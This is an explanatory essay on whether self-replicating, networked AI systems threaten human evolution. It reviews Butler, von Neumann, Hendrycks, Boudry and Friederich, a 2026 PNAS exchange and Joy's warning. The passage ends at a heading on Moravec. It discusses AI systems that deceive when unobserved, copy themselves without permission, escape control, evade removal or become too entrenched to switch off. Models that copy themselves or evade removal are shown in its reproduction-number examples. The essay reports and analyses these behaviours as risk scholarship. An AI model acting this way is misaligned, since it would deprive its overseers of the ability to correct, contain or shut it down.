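# Do self-replicating, networked computer systems threaten human evolution? What experts say and how to weigh it

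## What is being asked, and who has asked it

A self-replicating machine makes working copies of itself. Since the mid-nineteenth century, writers and scientists have asked what would happen to humans if such machines also evolved, as plants and animals do. For most of that time, nobody could build one. Computer networks made the question more practical, because a program can copy itself without a factory, as long as another computer will run it. AI systems that can operate a computer without step-by-step help have made it more practical still. Experts still give opposite answers, and a fair part of their disagreement comes from how the question is worded.

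### Three meanings of the threat

The phrase "a threat to human evolution" covers at least three worries. The first is displacement, in which humans die out or lose their place as the dominant species to machines. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer or stop an AI system. Either can happen without the other. A runaway program might do great damage but stop before it displaces humans, and people might willingly hand their place to machines. The third worry is that computers could change how humans evolve by changing who has children or which abilities help a person survive. This could happen even if no machine were out of control and humans were not dying out.

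Experts can seem to contradict each other when they mean different things by a threat to human evolution. According to the Goethe-Institut's *Artificial Intelligence*, the British cyberneticist Kevin Warwick opened his 1997 book *March of the Machines* with a prediction that an AI network and superior robots would subjugate mankind by the middle of the twenty-first century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) wrote that human evolution is still going on, "probably at an unusually fast pace", because the human habitat has changed so much recently. Warwick seems to see a threat and Bostrom seems not to, but they could both be right, because Warwick was writing about control and Bostrom about biology. Bostrom discusses existential risks, an especially severe class of catastrophe, separately from evolution.

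The word "networked" raises a further worry about loss of control. Prospect's *Lock up your laptops* describes a stock-market fall in which linked trading computers responded to heavy selling by selling still more, which nobody had predicted. The writer concludes that it is hard to predict how a network will behave from the individual computers in it, and calls the whole "a rapidly evolving alien being". The example supports the point about prediction, but it is weaker support for the description of an evolving being, because no computer in the story copied itself and the slide ended when people shut the markets.

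### Copying, growth and selection

Self-replication here means a system making a working copy of itself, including whatever the copy needs to make further copies. Gillings, Kemp and Hilbert (2016), in *Not so science fiction after all, the internet could out-evolve humanity*, start from the idea that living things accumulate and reproduce information, and that humans have now invented a second, digital way of doing so, which is growing astonishingly fast. That is true, but people do much of the digital copying, and the definition excludes cases like a photograph that someone sends to a thousand phones.

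A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds to input. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out many steps of a task by itself. To replicate, an agent would have to obtain its own weights, copy them to another computer powerful enough to run them, start the model there and reconnect it to its tools. If the new copy could not repeat these steps, it would produce no further copies.

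A population of copies grows if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before someone or something removes it. This average is the reproduction number, R, which epidemiologists also use for diseases. A population that starts with N copies will have about N × Rⁿ copies after n generations.

Suppose that 100 copies of a program are running on a network, that each makes a new copy every five days on average, and that defenders take six days on average to find and delete a copy. Each copy then leaves 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 new ones. After ten generations about 619 copies are running, and after twenty about 3,800. Now let the defenders speed up, so that a copy survives for only four days. The reproduction number falls to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and the 100 copies dwindle to about 11 after ten generations and to about one after twenty. The program is identical in both cases, so nobody can read its reproduction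 number off the program alone. A test that shows a system copying itself once leaves open whether it would spread. (Even above 1 the growth stops somewhere, when the program runs out of computers it can use.)

Natural selection changes a population when its members vary, pass on their traits, and leave different numbers of copies. A program that only makes identical copies of itself multiplies without evolving. Suppose the four-day and six-day programs above are two varieties on the same network, starting with 100 copies each. The six-day variety differs by one accidental change that makes it harder to find, and each variety passes its form on to its copies. After ten generations, the variety that is harder to find makes up about 98 percent of the population, even though nobody designed it to hide or chose which copies would survive.

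The economist Alfred Marshall put these conditions together for machines in about 1867, in a talk to a Cambridge discussion club described in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines. He imagined a machine that learns from experience and makes others like itself. The descendants might differ slightly from the parent by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would supply themselves most easily with fuel and stay active longest. He noted that selection would then operate fully by purely mechanical means. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) ask whether software could meet Marshall's conditions when they write of "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can themselves evolve by natural selection.

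### Butler's letter

Marshall's talk stayed unpublished until 1994. Later writers kept returning to an argument that had appeared a few years before the talk, in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Samuel Butler wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He was a recent Cambridge graduate who was running a sheep farm and had been reading Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

Butler's letter "Darwin Among the Machines", which appears in his *Canterbury Pieces*, begins by describing how quickly machines had advanced, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, while animals and plants had hardly changed. He suggests that people do for machines what natural selection does for living things, by keeping and improving the useful ones and letting the rest go. Because people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, he argues,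 they are creating their own successors, and humans will become to machines what dogs and horses are to humans.

Butler expects this servitude to be fairly comfortable. He argues that machines have reason to treat people well because they depend on them for fuel, repairs and, above all, reproduction. Until machines develop reproductive organs of their own, they rely on humans "for even the continuance of their species". He thinks they may eventually develop them, because people see a profit in machines that make machines. He ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and argues that if this is impossible, the servitude has already begun.

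That last step is the weakest, because a society can be unable to live without something and still control it. It is also unclear how seriously Butler meant any of this, and commentators still disagree over whether he was supporting Darwin's theory or criticising it. His point about reproduction has held up better. He saw that as long as humans copy the machines, they also choose which ones get copied, and that the situation would change if humans stopped doing the copying.

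Two years later, Butler attacked his own letter in "Lucubratio Ebria", which the same newspaper printed in July 1865. He called it a mistake to treat machines as living creatures and to expect their triumph, and he attributed the mistake to "a previous correspondent". He now argued that machines are extra limbs. In his examples, an umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, a pocket-book holds a man's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. He thought that people add such limbs to themselves, the useful ones persist, and each generation is shaped by the ones it inherits. On this view, machines have no future separate from people, but they change how humans develop.

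By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler had also found a darker side to that idea. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts his worry in the novel that machines might make people's powers so equal that physical weakness would no longer be a disadvantage, and that the human body would degenerate as a result. Within ten years, he had written about machines displacing people, becoming impossible to get rid of, and changing human evolution, and he had disagreed with himself along the way.

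### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Butler could not picture a machine's reproductive organs and joked about a fertile union between two steam engines. The mathematician John von Neumann described the logic of machine reproduction in a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata* ("automaton" here means any machine that follows fixed rules).

There seems at first to be a paradox. A machine that builds a copy of itself needs a full description of itself. If the description is part of the machine, then it must include a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's way out uses four components:

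- A is a builder. Give it an instruction that describes some machine, and it constructs that machine.
- B is a copier. Give it an instruction, and it produces a duplicate without interpreting what is on it.
- C is a controller. It has A build the machine that the instruction describes, has B duplicate the instruction, puts the duplicate into the new machine, and turns the result loose.
- The last component is the instruction itself. Call A, B and C together D, write an instruction that describes D, and insert it into D.

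Von Neumann's complete machine, which he called E, consists of a machine D and an instruction describing D. E follows the instruction to build another D, then copies the instruction and inserts the copy into the new D, making a second E. This avoids an infinite regress because the instruction does not have to contain a description of itself. Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene, and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material in a living cell.

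According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, von Neumann wanted to find the logical requirements for inherited variation, and said plainly that simpler arrangements could manage copying alone. His scheme meets those requirements. A random change to the part of the instruction that describes D will usually be fatal. But the instruction can also describe an additional device, F, that D builds alongside the copy of itself. A change confined to F leaves the machine able to reproduce, and its descendants inherit the altered device. Whether some variants leave more copies than others depends on the surroundings.

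Von Neumann placed his machine in a reservoir where all the parts it needed, of about a dozen kinds, floated ready-made in large numbers. *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of the history that covers Butler and Marshall, points out that he left out fuel and energy and gave the machine no way to repair itself. When he died in 1957, he had worked out only one version in detail, on an abstract grid of squares. One machine with its instruction tape took up roughly 200,000 squares, and about forty years passed before anyone ran even a simplified form of it on a computer.

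Von Neumann's result shows that nothing in logic prevents a machine from reproducing and passing on changes. It doesn't show how likely anyone is to build such a machine, and it gives no reason to think the machine would harm people. It does help explain why software is a more pressing case than robots. For a program, the internet is close to von Neumann's reservoir because it is full of working computers that already have electricity and operating systems. But people built those computers and keep them running, so the program would still have the dependence on people that Butler described.

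### A claim, a counter-claim and four positions

The Encyclopedia of World Problems, a reference work of the Union of International Associations (UIA), has an entry titled *Displacement of human intelligence by machine intelligence*. Its claim is that once machines are as intelligent as people, humans will cease to be the dominant species, and the machines will destroy or enslave them. The counter-claim also has humans giving way to machines, but it describes the machines as humanity's artificial children, free of the slow pace of biological evolution. Humans profit from their work for a while, and then the children leave and the parents "silently fade away".

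Both sides forecast displacement but disagree about whether it would be bad. The view that it will not happen appears in only one line of the claim, where people who hold it are dismissed as unrealistic. The entry contains no evidence for the shared forecast and no explanation of how the machines would reproduce or why people would be unable to stop them.

The wider debate has more room in it, and most participants stand near one of four positions:

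- The danger is grave and near, as Warwick held when he predicted machine rule by the middle of this century.
- The danger is real but conditional and probably distant, a view close to that of Maarten Boudry, whose 2026 reply to Müller and colleagues, which *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) cites, calls evolvable AI "not yet a Darwinian threat".
- Machine successors are welcome, a position near that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, expected people to migrate to machine consciousness and leave mortality behind.
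- What people do with machines matters more than what machines might do by themselves, a view that the AI expert who wrote *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* comes near in rejecting the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could redesign itself faster than humans evolve.

Warwick and Kurzweil each expected great changes at about the same date. They disagree largely about values, so further evidence about computers will not settle the whole dispute. The Los Angeles Times reports that some enthusiasts attribute the common revulsion at such forecasts to "species chauvinism". The reply depends on whether the machines that replaced people would have minds. The philosopher John Searle objected that brains deal in meanings as well as symbols. George Eliot had raised the same doubt in fiction in 1879, when one of her narrators imagined a planet of machines that do work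 as intricate as human language, with no consciousness to enjoy the result. If such machines replaced people, even someone free of species chauvinism would have little reason to welcome the change.

The dispute between the grave view and the conditional one is more open to evidence, because much of it concerns who controls the copying. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) takes seriously the concern that selection among AI systems could favour harmful traits, but adds that humans will, at least at first, decide which systems receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow. Experiments and observation can help show how long this human control lasts and what could end it.

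People could misuse these machines even if humans never lose control of them. In an essay on self-replicating technologies, the computer scientist Bill Joy quotes a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski that describes such a case. A tiny elite controls all the large machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. If that elite is ruthless, it may exterminate everyone else.

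## The argument from natural selection

Butler expected people to keep choosing which machines reproduce for as long as people did the copying. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks this choice protects people less than it seems to. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that companies and armies in fierce competition will have to adopt whichever AI systems work best, and that the systems that spread this way will tend to be bad for people even if nobody wants that.

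Many warnings about power-seeking AI rest instead on "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any goal. A sufficiently intelligent system may therefore do both, whatever its makers wanted from it. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry finds it strange that evolution has received so little attention in the debate, since it has a proven record of producing selfish and aggressive creatures and works as well in software as in living things. But he thinks Hendrycks draws the wrong conclusion from it.

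### How competition could act as selection

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks bases the first premise on the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal spread). These are much the same as Marshall's conditions for his imagined machines. AI agents differ because users adapt them to different jobs. New agents resemble old ones because engineers reuse designs, data and code. Some spread faster because customers buy them and competitors imitate them. A system can meet these conditions without copying itself, since Hendrycks also counts imitation and redesign as inheritance.

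One of his examples is the web browser. Internet Explorer lost its users, Chrome gained them, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the technology underlying Chrome. It's a fair example, but it also shows how easily a product passes Lewontin's test, which cars and breakfast cereals would pass too.

The central equation for how traits evolve, the Price equation, contains no biology either, as Hendrycks points out. In its simplest form it reads:

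change in the average of a trait = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. (The full equation has a second term for changes that happen during copying.)

Suppose that half the AI agents in a market are strict and never break the law (z = 0), while the other half are lax and break it when they are unlikely to get caught (z = 1). After a year, firms have 1.0 copies for every strict agent they started with and 1.2 for every lax one. The average is 1.1 and the covariance between z and the number of copies is 0.05, so the share of lax agents rises by 0.05 ÷ 1.1, or about 4.5 percentage points. If a regulator then fines firms so heavily that they prefer strict agents, the covariance turns negative and the share of lax agents falls.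 The equation applies in both cases because it has no term for who chooses the agents or why.

Hendrycks therefore needs a further reason to expect the first market rather than the second. He argues that an agent with weaker constraints has more options. It may seldom break the law, but it will do better when breaking the law gives it an advantage. In his account, firms that insist on agents with strict constraints, or on a human checking every decision, fall behind firms that don't. After months without a mistake, people stop checking the agents' work to save money, and then give them vaguer and larger tasks.

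He also thinks that competition has been eroding safety for decades. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was stronger but far harder to understand. Large language models then turned out to have abilities that their developers had not predicted, including some dangerous ones. This history supports his claim about competition, because developers did accept less transparency in return for better performance. It offers weaker support for his prediction that AI systems will behave selfishly, because a system can be harder to inspect without being more selfish.

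### What "selfish" means for a machine

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an individual's information to spread, often to the detriment of others. The individual need not intend this effect. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs knows nothing about genetics, but the killing makes their mother ready to mate sooner, so he leaves more offspring.

This definition covers a wide range of machine behaviour. Hendrycks writes that when an AI system takes over a task and leaves someone jobless, this is often selfish behaviour. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies the word to AI systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable ones. By this standard, an obedient machine can be selfish just because many people choose to use it. That makes the second premise easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming, because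 a labour-saving product is very different from a system that resists being switched off.

Hendrycks gives separate reasons to expect selection to favour the more dangerous traits. A company is more likely to discard an AI system that is easy to switch off than one its daily work depends on so heavily that switching it off would be a disaster, so the second kind tends to survive into the next generation of products. Deception could spread in a similar way. If developers remove every system they catch misbehaving, the ones that misbehave only when nobody is looking remain. Similarly, Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the tests, so regulators rewarded the ability to pass when they meant to reward clean engines.

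Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the main ways it does so would protect people from AI. Vampire bats trade favours by feeding hungry members of their group, but such exchanges last only while both sides have something to offer, and he expects people eventually to have little that an advanced AI system needs. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems are less closely related to people than cows are. Groups of cooperators can beat groups of cheats, yet a group made up only of AI systems might beat one that included people. More intelligent systems might reason their way to being good, but that would protect people only if moral truths exist, can be discovered and favour humans, and if the systems act on them.

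These arguments are reasonable, but they all concern AI systems that are far more capable than people and no longer depend on them. They have little bearing on the period before that, when companies still pay for the electricity and decide what to run. Hendrycks writes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle and thwart selection, and he recommends combining many imperfect safeguards so that each covers gaps in the others.

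### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this. They say Hendrycks uses a broad meaning of natural selection to show that AI systems undergo it, then a narrow one, blind selection in which nobody chooses, to predict how it will shape them. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the biology but argue that the difference matters enormously for predicting traits, because human breeding and selection in the wild can both meet Lewontin's conditions and still produce very different animals.

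Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs. People have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive individuals or stopped them from breeding. This process involves variation, heredity and unequal reproduction, yet its result is the opposite of selfish. Biologists commonly call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, so some regard the house cat as only partly domesticated because most cats choose their own mates. By this test, Boudry and Friederich consider present AI systems clearly domesticated. A company decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not bring it about by competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself.

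To show that selection comes in degrees, they borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. He imagines a "Darwinian space", in which each direction measures one feature of an evolving population, such as how accurately its members copy themselves. Typical biological evolution lies in one region of the space, and odder cases lie further away. Most computer viruses, for instance, multiply at different rates but have no source of mutations. Another direction is the smoothness of the "fitness landscape", meaning whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, so that a population can improve step by step. Boudry and Friederich think that AI development lies well away from the typical region:

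| Feature | Typical biological evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Unclear, but designers introduce at least some of it on purpose |
| Inheritance | Mostly from one or two parents, so that lineages branch like a tree | Companies borrow from one another and from older products, so that lineages tangle |
| Size of changes | Mostly small genetic steps | Sometimes large leaps or new designs from scratch |
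| Who selects | Nobody | People with some foresight |

They give the last row the most weight. They argue that even if the variation were random, having people choose the survivors would change what the process favours.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about advanced technology, makes a related argument that selection acts differently on AI systems than on animals. Animals have a drive to survive because selection acted on whole organisms, and those that died young left no descendants. In AI development, selection acts on how well systems do the tasks people set for them. A model can do well at this without keeping itself running, because its developers store it and start it when they want it. Hendrycks's example of an entangled product partly answers this, since companies do keep software that they would struggle to replace. But that pressure acts on a product after release,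 and it is much weaker than the one that shaped animals.

Boudry and Friederich say that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some people breed fighting dogs, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would be domesticating them in the same sense. They fear an AI system that "goes feral" and copies itself without human supervision. If the copies varied, blind selection would take over again. They illustrate this by quoting the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines a walled park where millions of robots fight over the factory that makes robots, and only the winners reproduce.

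Market competition might do the same damage even if people stayed nominally in charge. Boudry and Friederich respond to this concern with the history of two other risky technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Security failures in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power predicted that competition would weaken reactor safety, but safety standards rose.

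The examples show that competition does not always erode safety. But both industries had strict regulators, and an air crash is impossible to hide. If an AI system flatters its users or conceals a fault, customers may never find out, and so cannot punish the company. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is also harder to regulate because it has far more uses than a reactor, and hence more ways to fail, and because engineers poorly understand how it works inside. They answer that plant breeders also worked for centuries without understanding heredity. Breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, but their ignorance did not make their selection blind.

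They argue that deception cannot explain where a system's selfishness came from, because a system that hides its selfishness from its developers must already be selfish. This is a good reply to the worry that a machine might scheme. It works less well against Hendrycks's Volkswagen example, in which tests filter out visible faults and leave hidden ones, even if nothing was scheming at the start. Against that example, they have to rely on their other reply, that hidden selfishness would need to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this to happen.

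Boudry and Friederich's conclusion is also limited to natural selection and does not rule out other dangers from AI. An AI system that escaped human control might plan its own improvement intelligently, which they think would not be blind selection either. They concede that if a deceptive AI caused a catastrophe, it would be little comfort that natural selection was not the cause.

### The exchange in PNAS

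In PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry suggested on 20 April 2026 that evolvable AI could bring about a new major evolutionary transition. These transitions are rare changes in what counts as an evolving individual or in how information is passed on, such as the origin of multicellular life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist who helped to develop the idea of major evolutionary transitions.

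Everyone in the exchange agrees that AI systems evolving outside human control would be dangerous. Boudry thinks such systems should probably be banned, and that some are likely to escape human control one day, by accident or through malice. He and the three scientists disagree about how soon that is likely to happen, whether selection by many different people amounts to blind selection, and whether making AI systems more capable weakens human control over them.

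The April paper distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people decide which systems get copied, from an ecosystem scenario, in which systems copy themselves and no human chooses the survivors. This closely matches the distinction between domesticated and feral animals. Its examples of the ecosystem scenario are confined experiments such as Tierra, a world of small self-copying programs. It claims that some current research methods, including the self-improving Darwin Gödel Machine, are gradually moving towards that scenario.

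The scientists think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. People bred cattle for milk and maize for size, and neither trait affected whether farmers could control them. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. The systems would not need to be cleverer than people to do harm, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The rabies virus, for example, has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects. The announcement adds that AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for lucky mutations.

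The point about farm animals is only partly right, since dog breeders selected for controllability itself. The rest is harder to dismiss, because customers do pay for more capable AI, and a more capable system would have more ways to evade its owners if it ever acted against them.

The paper also objects that Boudry and Friederich imagine one farmer with one herd. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses the model may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals may select for skill at attack. The scientists write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", in a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*.

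The paper's remedies include gates on replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material, according to its abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In its announcement, the institute goes further and says that central human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be "absolute and complete". It is hard to see how anyone could achieve that for models whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

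Boudry's commentary in PNAS was titled "Domesticated, not feral". It condensed the long online essay about brooms, as he explains in *What Does AI Want?*, and the essay sets out the arguments in full. (The brooms come from Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who splits an enchanted broom with an axe and gets two.)

He replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Countless farmers produced medieval crop varieties without any central plan, and dog owners with different tastes bred many different kinds of dog. If anything, he thinks, a variety of selectors makes AI systems less likely to all converge on the same selfish type. People who breed a model for addictiveness or crime may do harm, as tobacco companies did when they designed cigarettes, but that harm serves human purposes.

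By Godfrey-Smith's standard, though, the dispute has no sharp answer. Darwin placed "unconscious selection" between deliberate breeding and nature, because people can change a breed just by keeping the animals they like. A crowded market in AI models also seems to fall in between, because users have purposes but nobody intends the overall result. Boudry is right that users' purposes matter, but whether users can see what they are choosing matters at least as much. Hendrycks notes that training meant to reward a system for telling the truth actually rewards it for saying what people *think* is true. Users' combined choices could similarly favour flattery even if every user wanted honesty.

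Boudry cites chess computers to dispute the claim that machines become harder to control as they become more capable. Programmers have improved them for decades, and they now beat every grandmaster, yet they are no harder to switch off. This example is weaker than he needs. In their joint paper, he and Friederich used a chess program to illustrate a system that lacks "situational awareness", meaning any conception of what it is or how it affects the world. They also reported that many people expect companies to build systems that do have it, because such systems will be more powerful. The chess program shows that skill can grow without any drive to dominate, but not what happens when the skill includes understanding one's own situation.

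Boudry points out that people set the tests that decide which versions survive in the Darwin Gödel Machine. He attributes the apparent deception in language models mostly to their training on human writing, which leads a model placed in a story about a rogue AI to continue the story. He adds that companies select against such behaviour by retraining models that show it. He also rejects the scientists' warning of a "Wuhan moment" for AI, because AI systems lack the very long history of blind selection for infectiousness behind the virus that caused COVID-19.

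Boudry argues that even escaped systems would not necessarily end humanity. He notes that defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He allows one exception, the large animals that humans helped to wipe out in the late Pleistocene. In that case the newcomer was the more intelligent species, which is the comparison Hendrycks would make. Boudry replies that people, unlike the mammoths, would have obedient AI systems to help them hunt down the escaped ones. That seems plausible if the obedient systems stay obedient and are at least as capable as the escaped ones.

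Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They appealed to the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty does not justify delaying action when the possible damage is grave, and then addressed Boudry's specific points.

The most substantial point concerns testing. As AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, because nobody can predict their future conduct from their inner workings. That makes rare and catastrophic faults harder for any breeder to catch. Darwin noticed the same limit in people's breeding of animals and plants, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters".

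If a system fails badly once in every million tasks, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure. If customers then give the system ten million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. A breeder who controls every copy could still release such a system in good faith, so the reply does show that breeding can go wrong. But the example concerns accidents, and the reply gives no reason why rare failures should add up, over generations, to a drive to escape, or why breeding should give way to natural selection.

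Müller and colleagues address how near the danger is by citing tests in which AI models copied themselves without permission. They say this behavior did not evolve, but that it matters because it could make the ecosystem scenario possible. They also accept that the coronavirus first evolved in animals. Their comparison was about warning signs, since scientists already knew how such diseases reach people, and stricter rules could have made that less likely.

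The reply is less persuasive in answering Boudry's criticism that their estimate of the danger is overstated. They answer that their "intuition" agrees with that of Hendrycks, a leading expert on AI safety. Agreement between experts is some evidence, but Boudry and Friederich had set out to criticise Hendrycks's argument, so citing his intuition does not answer them.

Eight days later the journal published a letter by two researchers in India who wanted to make the question measurable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until they have a repeatable way of telling when a system has crossed from one to the other. They propose checking the whole agentic system, including the tools and memory around the model, for five properties:

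- It can start new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass on to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting its own instructions or merging with another model.
- Something favours some variants over others, whether a benchmark, the market or success at evading removal.
- It can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

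Developers of high-impact systems would also keep lineage records of the prompts, memories and modifications that went into each version. A system could not obtain computing power or deploy itself on its own, and developers would have to test in advance that they could shut it down.

This is the most practical contribution to the exchange. It might settle some of the dispute over crowds of selectors, because an inspector can look for all five properties without first deciding whether a market counts as blind. Despite its title, the letter contains no numerical thresholds, and its limits are mostly prohibitions. The five properties also leave out how quickly people find and delete copies, which the reproduction number depends on.

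### A worked example of imperfect removal

The April paper claims that measures to remove an evolving population will select for the ability to evade them unless the measures are completely effective, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The claim has a good basis in biology. *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of periodicity in treatment coverage* reports that both experiments and theory support the idea that imperfect treatments can change how readily a disease spreads and how much harm it does.

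Suppose a program has 1,000,000 ordinary copies and one resistant copy. In each round both groups double, and then defenders remove 99.9 percent of the ordinary copies but only 40 percent of the resistant ones. Ordinary copies therefore multiply by 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 per round, and resistant copies by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The last column of the table shows what happens if defenders instead remove 60 percent of the resistant copies, which then multiply by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

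| After round | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies, 40% removed | Resistant copies, 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | almost 0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0 | 9,100 | almost 0 |
| 76 | 0 | 1,040,000 | almost 0 |

With 40 percent removal, the defenders would think they had won after three rounds, when fewer than two copies remain on average. By round 76 the population is back above a million, and every copy is resistant. (The figures are averages. If each copy survives or dies independently, a single resistant copy has a 44 percent chance of dying out by bad luck, even though its numbers grow on average.)

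The defenders did not create the resistant copy, and removal slowed its growth. After ten rounds there were six resistant copies. Without removal, the number would have doubled every round and reached about 1,000. But removal raised their *share* of the population from one in a million to nearly all of it. Removal can increase the number of resistant copies only if the two kinds compete, say for a limited supply of computers, so that clearing out the ordinary copies makes room. Doctors and farmers face this problem with drugs and pesticides. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* describes a view widely accepted in agriculture, that containing a pest instead of trying to wipe it out can keep a chemical useful for longer. Its own analysis of treating patients finds that containment helps in some situations and fails sooner than standard treatment in others.

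If defenders increase removal of the resistant copies to 60 percent per round, the lineage dies out. The copies double each round, so removing more than half of them is enough to shrink the population. The claim that only complete control works is therefore too strong for a population whose resistance stays fixed.

Müller and colleagues would challenge that last condition because they worry that the resistant copies will keep changing. At a factor of 0.8, one resistant copy leads to about five further copies before the line ends. If one new copy in a thousand is even harder to remove, the chance that such a variant appears before then is about half a percent. If the defenders wait until there are 1,000 resistant copies, the dying lineage will make about 5,000 more, and roughly five of them will be harder to remove, so an improvement in defence that would have ended the problem early may come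 too late.

Boudry would challenge the first line of the table, which starts with a million programs copying themselves without permission, one of which already carries a resistance it can pass on. He thinks current research is not producing such a population. He would also object to holding the defenders at 40 percent for 76 rounds, because people who fight computer viruses update their methods once they recognise a new threat. Hendrycks might say the least realistic assumption is that anyone is trying to remove the copies at all. In his scenario, the systems spread because companies profit from them, and by the time people want to switch them off, too much else depends on them.

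## The argument from technological trends, and the limits society sets

While the dispute over evolvable AI is about what selection would do to machines, Bill Joy's warning of April 2000 began with the machines and how fast engineers were improving them. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a Wired magazine essay, Joy (2000) argued that people were close to building things that could copy themselves and get out of control. He had co-founded Sun Microsystems and written much of the Berkeley version of Unix, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of computers.

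### Joy's argument, step by step

1. Computing power will keep growing. Joy had expected progress to run into physical limits in about 2010, until a physicist told him in 1999 that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. He now expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 by 2030.
2. That much power could make an intelligent robot possible, and from there he thought it "only a small step" to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself.
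3. Robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines (machines built at the scale of molecules) can all self-replicate. A bomb explodes once, but one replicator can become many.
4. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies require mainly knowledge, so a small group could cause a disaster, by accident or on purpose.
5. Defences will not be ready in time, and may be as dangerous as what they defend against.
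6. People should therefore give up the most dangerous lines of research, which Joy called "relinquishment". His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which the 1972 treaty against them later reinforced.

In the first step, computing power grows a million-fold over thirty years, which would require about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. The second step is much weaker, because faster chips do not by themselves produce a program that can think, and a thinking robot would still need mines, factories and electricity to build another robot.

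Joy had struggled for decades to make software reliable, so he expected a future full of intelligent robots to go wrong. But if engineers have such trouble making simple things work, that is also a reason to doubt that they would have self-copying robots by 2030.

The third and fourth steps don't depend on the second, because an engineered germ can copy itself without any intelligence. Joy's main worry about genetic engineering was that someone would use it to create a plague. That would require only a capable laboratory and a person who intends harm or has an accident.

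Networked computers play a small part in Joy's warning. He had worked on networks for much of the previous 25 years, and he wrote that uncontrolled replication on them "at worst" disables a machine or takes down a network. He feared physical replicators more because they could do substantial damage outside the computer.

### Moravec's robots and the marsupials

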